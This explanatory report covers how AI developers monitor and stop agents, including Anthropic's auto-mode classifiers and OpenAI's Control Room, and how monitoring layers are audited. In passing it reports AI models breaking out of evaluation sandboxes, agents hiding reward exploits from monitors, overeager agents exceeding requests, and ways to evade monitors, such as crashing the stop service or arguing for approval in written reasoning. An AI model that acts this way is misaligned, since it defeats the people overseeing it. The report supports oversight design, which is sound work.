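For the most dangerous actions, a fixed rule may be better than an estimate. Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that works while its user is away, has several such rules. It needs the user's approval for every payment, and it can't trade securities or move money between bank accounts even with approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026).

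### Anthropic's checks before an action

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission at each turn, and Anthropic reports that they approved about 93% of the requests. The company later offered auto mode, in which a classifier judges actions before the agent carries them out. Anthropic lists auto-mode classifiers among the safeguards on its most autonomous internal agents.

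In auto mode, a fast filter picks out suspicious actions, and a second stage examines those more carefully. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 actions from real traffic and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what the user asked for.

| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

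The stopping rule can help choose between the fast filter alone and both stages. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful and the monitor misses them at the same rates. The filter alone would catch about nine and block 849 harmless actions, while both stages together would catch about eight and block 40. Using the filter alone would block about 809 more harmless actions to catch roughly one more harmful one, which is worthwhile only if a missed harmful action does at least about 780 times as much harm as a false block. A company could use the filter alone for irreversible actions and both stages for everything else. The choice is less clear than these figures suggest, because the 17% miss rate for both stages comes from only 52 overeager actions, and its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%.

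After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic added a stricter monitor to its internal evaluations. A classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape the testing environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring, which sends about 50 cases a week to people, can't stop an action as it happens. Ending the task immediately suits evaluations because staff can usually rerun one that was stopped. When outside organizations test its pre-release models without the usual cyber safeguards, Anthropic also asks them to have a monitor end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

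### OpenAI's alerts and its Control Room

OpenAI has relied more on alerts that lead to work being stopped. In the September incident, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes of the model reaching the internet. NDTV Profit reports that when paging is on, the most urgent alerts typically reach security and training staff within 15 minutes, and that some critical alerts pause the work automatically.

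Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that for other likely breaches of critical security boundaries, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing when unsure is the right default when the threshold is low.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a system called Control Room that carries out the stops. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Every research job receives an ID. When a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that job still has permission. OpenAI put this critical check in that software rather than in the code of individual jobs because researchers often change the job code. A monitor can order a stop directly, and the model stops producing output for that job within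 35 seconds. The delay comes from a cache that OpenAI uses to handle the volume of requests.

Control Room cuts off the model, but the rest of the job can keep running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A script that an agent had already started could presumably keep deleting files. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. This could halt a lot of legitimate work, but otherwise an agent or an attacker could avoid being stopped by crashing the service.

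In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. If staff had then used their full 30 minutes to check the alert and Control Room had taken 35 seconds, the agents would have lost access to the model about an hour after escaping, more than 29 hours before the breach. The replay was OpenAI's own test, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

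The calculation also assumes that somebody was at work. The attack began in an evaluation, where alerts reach people only during working hours. Over a weekend, the wait would have been 63 hours, about twice the warning time. An automatic pause would have avoided the wait.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Stopping work can be much more disruptive. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models until 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. CIOL reports that the company hasn't disclosed how often Control Room ends jobs or how many of those stops were false, so outsiders can't tell whether its threshold is sensible.

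### Toyota's cord and the MERIT trial

Toyota has long let assembly workers stop the production line. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which summons a team leader. The line keeps moving to the end of that section of work, then stops unless the leader has resolved the problem. Mishina (1992), in a Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant, reports that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line.

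Workers can pull the cord on slight suspicion because most pulls take only a few moments of a leader's time. When the line stops, it stops after workers have completed their current steps. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is similar in that the work stops unless somebody clears it. But Toyota's factories differed from others in many ways, so we can't tell from a case study how much the cord itself improved quality.

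Hospitals have tested a related idea in a randomized trial, with less encouraging results. A medical emergency team is a group of critical-care staff that anyone on a ward can call directly if a patient's breathing, pulse, blood pressure or consciousness crosses a set limit, or if the caller is simply worried. In the MERIT trial (Hillman and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2005), 12 Australian hospitals introduced these teams and 11 continued as before.

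Ward staff used the new system. Hospitals with the teams had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. The primary outcome, which combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care, occurred 5.3 times per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 times without them. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Several explanations are possible. The teams may not work, or the four months hospitals had to introduce them may have been too short. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell across the two groups combined, so care may also have improved in the comparison hospitals. The trial may have had too few hospitals to detect a modest benefit. The outcome measure could also count a team's correct decision to move a patient to intensive care as a bad outcome.

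Staff also often failed to call the team. They called it for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. Software can act every time its criteria are met, without human hesitation. But the criteria still have to pick out the right cases, and somebody has to respond usefully after the software stops the work.

### Errors that look ordinary when they happen

Early interruption is difficult because the monitor has to judge an action before its consequences appear. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with teams of AI agents. At each step, an AI auditor saw only the record so far and either let the run continue or raised an alarm. It had to find the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made a failed run succeed. Whether a step fits that definition depends on how the run ends, which a live monitor can't observe.

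In one run, a search agent returned the town of Horwich when the correct answer was Bolton, and the managing agent accepted it. A wrong but plausible search result, such as the name of a real town, can look just like a correct one. The model Gemini 3 Flash raised an alarm one step before the error, on the managing agent's planning, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised none. The researchers' auditor, a small model trained for this task, named the right agent but placed the error two steps after it occurred.

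Across the researchers' test runs, their small auditor raised false alarms on 2.4% of sound runs and located the exact step of the error in 59.5% of failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised false alarms on 43.2% of sound runs and located the exact step in 54.0% of failed ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 runs contained a decisive error, the small auditor would find the exact step in about 60 of them and interrupt about 240 sound runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would find about 54 and interrupt nearly 4,300.

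The small auditor had an advantage because the researchers built its training data the same way as the test data. On a separate set of failed runs, it still found the right step 58% of the time, but that set included no sound runs, so it can't show how often the auditor raises false alarms. The auditor also did much worse on open-ended tasks, such as searching for information, than on mathematics and coding.

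False alarms accumulate over a long run because the monitor makes many decisions. If errors are independent, auto mode's rate of 0.4% per action gives a run of 50 harmless actions an 18% chance of at least one false block, and a run of 200 a 55% chance. A rate that looks low for a single action may therefore be too high for a system that ends the run at the first alarm.

A monitor may estimate an action's risk better if it considers the agent's recent errors. Yan and colleagues found that taking earlier errors into account improved their predictions of errors in agents' logs. The evidence is preliminary because the held-out coding sessions contained only 52 errors. If the pattern is real, an action's chance of harm might rise from 0.05% to 0.15% just after an error, enough to cross a threshold of 0.1%. Yan and colleagues add that slow detection may let errors accumulate before a person takes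 over, although their model assumes that the supervisor sees errors promptly.

### Pressure to weaken the monitor

A company that follows the stopping rule may see hundreds of false stops for each real one, and the people they interrupt will want a less sensitive monitor. Anthropic calls approval fatigue "a serious issue" for Claude Duet, because people who get too many requests may approve them without much thought. Specialists can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' flags on training environments, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

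A company can include this risk in *C*. Suppose a false stop costs $20 in lost time and a real stop prevents $20,000 of harm, which gives a threshold of 0.1%. Suppose also that each false stop has a one-in-1,000 chance of persuading the team to turn the monitor off for a month, and that the monitor prevents $100,000 of harm a month. That adds $100 to the cost of a false stop and raises the threshold to 0.6%. The company should then make somewhat fewer stops, but false stops should still far outnumber real ones.

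Making each stop less disruptive would help more. If a second AI model can clear most alarms within seconds, as in auto mode's second stage, people will notice far fewer of them. The team that loses time to false stops also shouldn't set the threshold alone, because it bears *C* while customers or outsiders may suffer most of *H*.

### Auditing the monitor

Reviewers can estimate what share of a monitor's stops are false by reading a random sample of all its stops. This is harder than checking a summary, because the blocked action never happened and the reviewer has to judge what it would have done. For some actions, staff can run the same command in an isolated copy of the system to see what it does. To find misses, reviewers need a sample of what the monitor allowed, like the 5% that OpenAI takes from activity its probes don't flag. They also need planted harmful actions to test whether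 the monitor catches them.

Diario TI reports that two outside testers, METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found serious faults in an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August 2026. About 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If 10% of traffic goes unreviewed, a monitor that recognizes 83% of the harmful actions it reviews would catch only about 75% of all harmful actions. An agent could also postpone monitoring indefinitely by never handing control back to the user. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults.

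METR tested part of Anthropic's monitoring in March. It found that changing one setting made an agent's traffic much less likely to be monitored, and that very basic attempts at manipulation fooled the monitors.

More information can make a monitor worse. In an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1% of actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. The reasoning included justifications for the actions, which the monitor apparently accepted. Auto mode removes the agent's own messages before judging an action, so that the agent can't argue for its approval. But written reasoning can also reveal a harmful plan, so a company should test the monitor on the same planted cases with and without the reasoning.

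Interrupts that lower a model's reward in training can also teach it to hide misbehavior, just as training on audit findings can. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their rewards while concealing this in their reasoning. When a misalignment monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and investigates while training continues. Anthropic also modified its training classifier to avoid rewarding evasion. OpenAI's approach reduces the incentive to hide, but investigating during training can't block an action beforehand, so the company relies heavily on isolation to limit what a model can do.

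## How far one review budget goes across the four designs

Suppose people have time to read 1,000 of the 10,000 raw records before the next report is due, and they recognize every serious record they read. If they choose the 1,000 at random, they should find about one of the ten serious records, and 35% of the time they will find none. If they find none, they can say with 95% confidence only that the 10,000 records include no more than 28 serious ones.

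They could start with the direct flags instead. At 90% sensitivity, the monitor from the earlier example sends about 109 flags, nine of them real. Reading those leaves 891 readings for random unflagged records. If people find nothing serious in that sample, up to 31 serious records could still remain. Reading the flags first raises the number found from one to nine, but slightly weakens the evidence about what is left, because 109 fewer readings go to the random sample.

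Finding serious records and showing that few remain take different kinds of reading. Finding each of the nine flagged serious records takes about 12 readings. Finding a tenth by reading unflagged records at random would take nearly 5,000 more readings on average.

### The same trade-off in tax audits and document searches

Tax agencies face this choice every year. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) simulated nine years of audits using data from the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. Each year, a selection method chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns. Choosing at random recovered $12.7 million in total and gave an unbiased estimate of how much tax people underreport. Choosing the returns with the highest predicted underreporting recovered $43.6 million, but the estimate was off by 16% on average.

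A mixed method did well at both recovering money and producing estimates. It grouped returns by predicted underreporting and sampled more from the riskier groups, but gave every return some chance of selection. It then weighted each result to correct for the unequal chances. The method recovered $40.5 million and its estimates had almost no bias, although they varied about 1.7 times as much as those from random audits.

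A company could select agent records in the same way, but it would gain less. Nearly half of the randomly audited returns needed an adjustment of at least $200, so a few hundred audits always found plenty of errors. When only one record in 1,000 is serious, samples from the low-risk groups will usually contain no serious records, and weighting the results cannot produce a tight limit on the rate of such records.

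Document searches are a closer match, because relevant documents can be rare. Researchers reviewing medical studies often have software rank thousands of documents, then read from the top. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), which covers similar searches in legal cases, notes that relevant documents lie further apart as the search continues, so finding each extra percentage point of them takes more reading. In *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, reviewers who wanted statistical evidence that they had found 95% of the relevant documents saved only 15% to 17% of the reading on average. *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* compares 15 rules for deciding when to stop, using 81 data sets. Only one rule reliably met its target, and it stopped later than necessary.

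Planted records provide evidence with less reviewing. If the company plants 100 serious records and the monitor flags 90 of them, along with nine real ones, it probably missed about one real record. Allowing for chance in both counts, the company could be at least 90% confident that the monitor missed no more than five, compared with 31 from the random sample. But the limit of five holds only if the planted records are as easy to recognize as the real ones.

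### Adding a second tree and an interrupt

The company also has its ordinary top report, which lists about eight of the ten serious records along with ten false items. Checking all 18 entries means reading 18 raw records. With a second, independent summary tree, the two reports together list 9.7 of the serious records on average, and checking every entry in both takes about 30 readings.

Most of the extra work is computation. An AI system has to read all 10,000 raw records for the first tree, again for the second tree, again for the monitor that raises flags, and once more for interrupts, while the agents are working. Using all four designs together takes about 40,000 AI readings. How much people read depends only on how many entries, flags and stops they have to check.

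An interrupt can use up many readings on false stops. If each of the 10,000 records had 50 actions, about 1,800 records would contain at least one false stop at auto mode's rate of false blocks. A person who had to clear them all would run out of readings a little over halfway through. If the interrupt covered only the 100 records whose agents could do severe damage, about 18 would contain a false stop.

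| Design | What it bounds | Human reading in the example | Main assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | The number of serious records the layers lost: at most 28 after 1,000 clean readings | 1,000 raw records | Every record is in the log and has a chance of selection | It usually misses the one record that matters |
| Second summary tree | The share of serious records missing from both reports, if planted records have measured it | About 30 raw records | The trees rarely lose the same items | Both leave out the same item, and their agreement looks reassuring |
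| Direct flags | The share of serious records that get no flag, if planted records have measured it | About 109 raw records | The monitor recognizes the harm and somebody reads the flag | The harm is of an unfamiliar kind, or there are more flags than people can read |
| Interrupt | The harm that continues after the monitor reacts, but not the number of errors | About 18 records with false stops, or 1,800 if it covers everything | The danger is recognizable before the action takes effect | The action looks ordinary, or staff weaken the monitor after too many false stops |

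Even when a flag or interrupt works as intended, the response to it can leave the error in place. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. Something flagged a problem in 29 of them, and agents tried to recover in 34, but no attempt fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it. This suggests that a person should check what a stopped agent believes before letting it continue.

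A sensible plan for the 1,000 readings would start with the raw records for every flag and every entry in both reports, about 130 in all. People could then read all 100 records from the most dangerous agents, including any with false stops. That leaves about 770 readings for a random sample of the rest. If the sample contains no serious records, up to 36 could remain unread, but only among agents that could do little damage.

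### Which assumptions change the ranking

The next table compares three ways to follow up on the first top report. It shows the share of serious records the company learns about, including those already in that report. In the base case, all failures are independent. The figures leave out any readings that remain after people check the flags or the second report, which would add about one percentage point at most.

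| Assumption | Random audit | Second tree | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 83% | 97% | 98% |
| Monitor catches 70% of serious records instead of 90% | 83% | 97% | 94% |
| Correlation of 0.5 with the first tree's losses | 83% | 89% | 92% |
| Correlation of 0.5 for the monitor, 0.24 for the second tree | 83% | 93% | 92% |
| Reviewers recognize 54% of serious records | 45% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 serious records instead of 10 | 83% | 97% | 98% |

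The monitor's sensitivity can change the ranking of the designs. If failures are independent, flags beat a second tree only when the monitor catches more than 81% of serious records, the share that a tree delivers. Flags beat random reading unless the monitor misses about nine in ten serious records.

The ranking also changes if correlation differs between the designs. Flags are slightly worse than a second tree if the monitor uses the same model as the first tree and the second tree uses a different model, with a correlation of 0.24. That is the lowest correlation between AI judges reported in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, so a company shouldn't count on getting it. A second tree would be worse than random reading only if its correlation with the first exceeded about 0.88.

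Lower reviewer sensitivity does not change the ranking of the designs, but it reduces their performance more than the other factors do, because people have to recognize a serious record however it reaches them. At 54% sensitivity, the rate in the browser-agent study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the best design delivers barely half of the serious records, and the random audit's limit after 1,000 clean readings rises from 28 to about 53. Better tools or training for reviewers could therefore help more than another AI system. An automatic interrupt depends less on reviewers, although people still have to decide what happens after the stop.

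The number of serious records doesn't change the order either, assuming the summaries have room for them all. With 100 serious records, there would be about 189 flags, still within the budget. A random audit would also measure the total better, since 1,000 readings should find about ten serious records, enough to estimate the total at roughly 50 to 180.

### Review effort in a clinical test

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, estimated how much human review 16 AI systems would need in order to reach a required level of reliability. The systems answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated its confidence. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician, so low confidence served as a flag. If a share *c* of answers skips review and a share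 *a* of those is correct, while reviewers get a share *h* right, then

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

The researchers chose each system's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

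Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right, and no clinicians took part in these reviews. The gap between the two systems depends heavily on the 90% figure.

| Assumed share of reviewed cases that people get right | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The system whose confidence is less informative needs far more review than the other when reviewers are less accurate, but almost the same amount when they are perfect. Across all the systems and targets tested, lowering reviewer accuracy from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review from 53% to 76%.

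The comparison at a single target is also rough. Systems tend to output round numbers, which limits the possible thresholds, so a small change in the target can greatly increase the amount of review. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate alone as MiniMax-M3 and ranked its own answers better, but 62% of its cases needed review, compared with 34% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold made it more reliable than the target required.

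Even with the better of the two systems in the main comparison, people had to check almost 300 of every 1,000 cases to meet a target that still allowed 24% of answers to be wrong. Wrong answers were common in this test, so reviewers could find some in almost any set of cases they read. The result is weak evidence of the effort needed to find one serious record in 1,000, but it shows that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human reading it will require.

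### Layers that share a model or a log

If several designs tend to miss the same serious records, a company that multiplies their miss rates will underestimate how many records they all miss. Each of the two trees loses 18.5% of serious records and the monitor misses 10%. If each pair of the three has a correlation of 0.5, all three miss between 5.3% and 7.7% of serious records, at least 15 times the 0.34% that multiplying gives.

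Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this kind of multiplication on checks that decide whether an agent's action should go ahead. The test set included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these. Multiplying their miss rates predicts that 1.1% would get past both judges, but 5.2% did. The prediction was much closer when one of the judges was paired with a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, compared with a predicted 1.4%.

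Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers. For layers with equal miss rates, this is

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(miss rate of one layer)

The two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 layers. If an action that a judge refers to a person counts as missed, all four judges in the study are together equivalent to only 1.65 layers.

Making one layer more accurate doesn't necessarily help the layers catch more together. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by 20%, but they caught nothing that groups of three judges had missed. An independent layer can also miss too much to be enough. The original rules missed 53% of unfamiliar actions, which mostly involved cloud systems and databases. Yang also warns that the data don't prove the rules and judges are independent, and that no attacker was trying to get past both.

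Some of the apparent protection depended on human reviewers who weren't part of the test. One judge often referred actions to a person instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. The 9.8% figure is the relevant one for a company that has no time left to read referrals.

According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI-written programs also found substantial shared failure. The paper cites a study of twelve models in which a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the reliability gain expected if the programs had failed independently.

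Even different models will miss the same record if it isn't in the log they all read. Suppose 2% of serious records never reach the log. The two trees and the monitor together then miss at least 2%, and about 2.3% if their other failures are independent, which is seven times the 0.34% from multiplying their miss rates. Adding a third tree or reading all 10,000 logged records wouldn't bring this below 2%. An interrupt that checks actions as they happen may still catch these cases, but only if the unlogged agents have to pass through it. Matching the log against task receipts can reveal missing records without using any of the 1,000 human readings.
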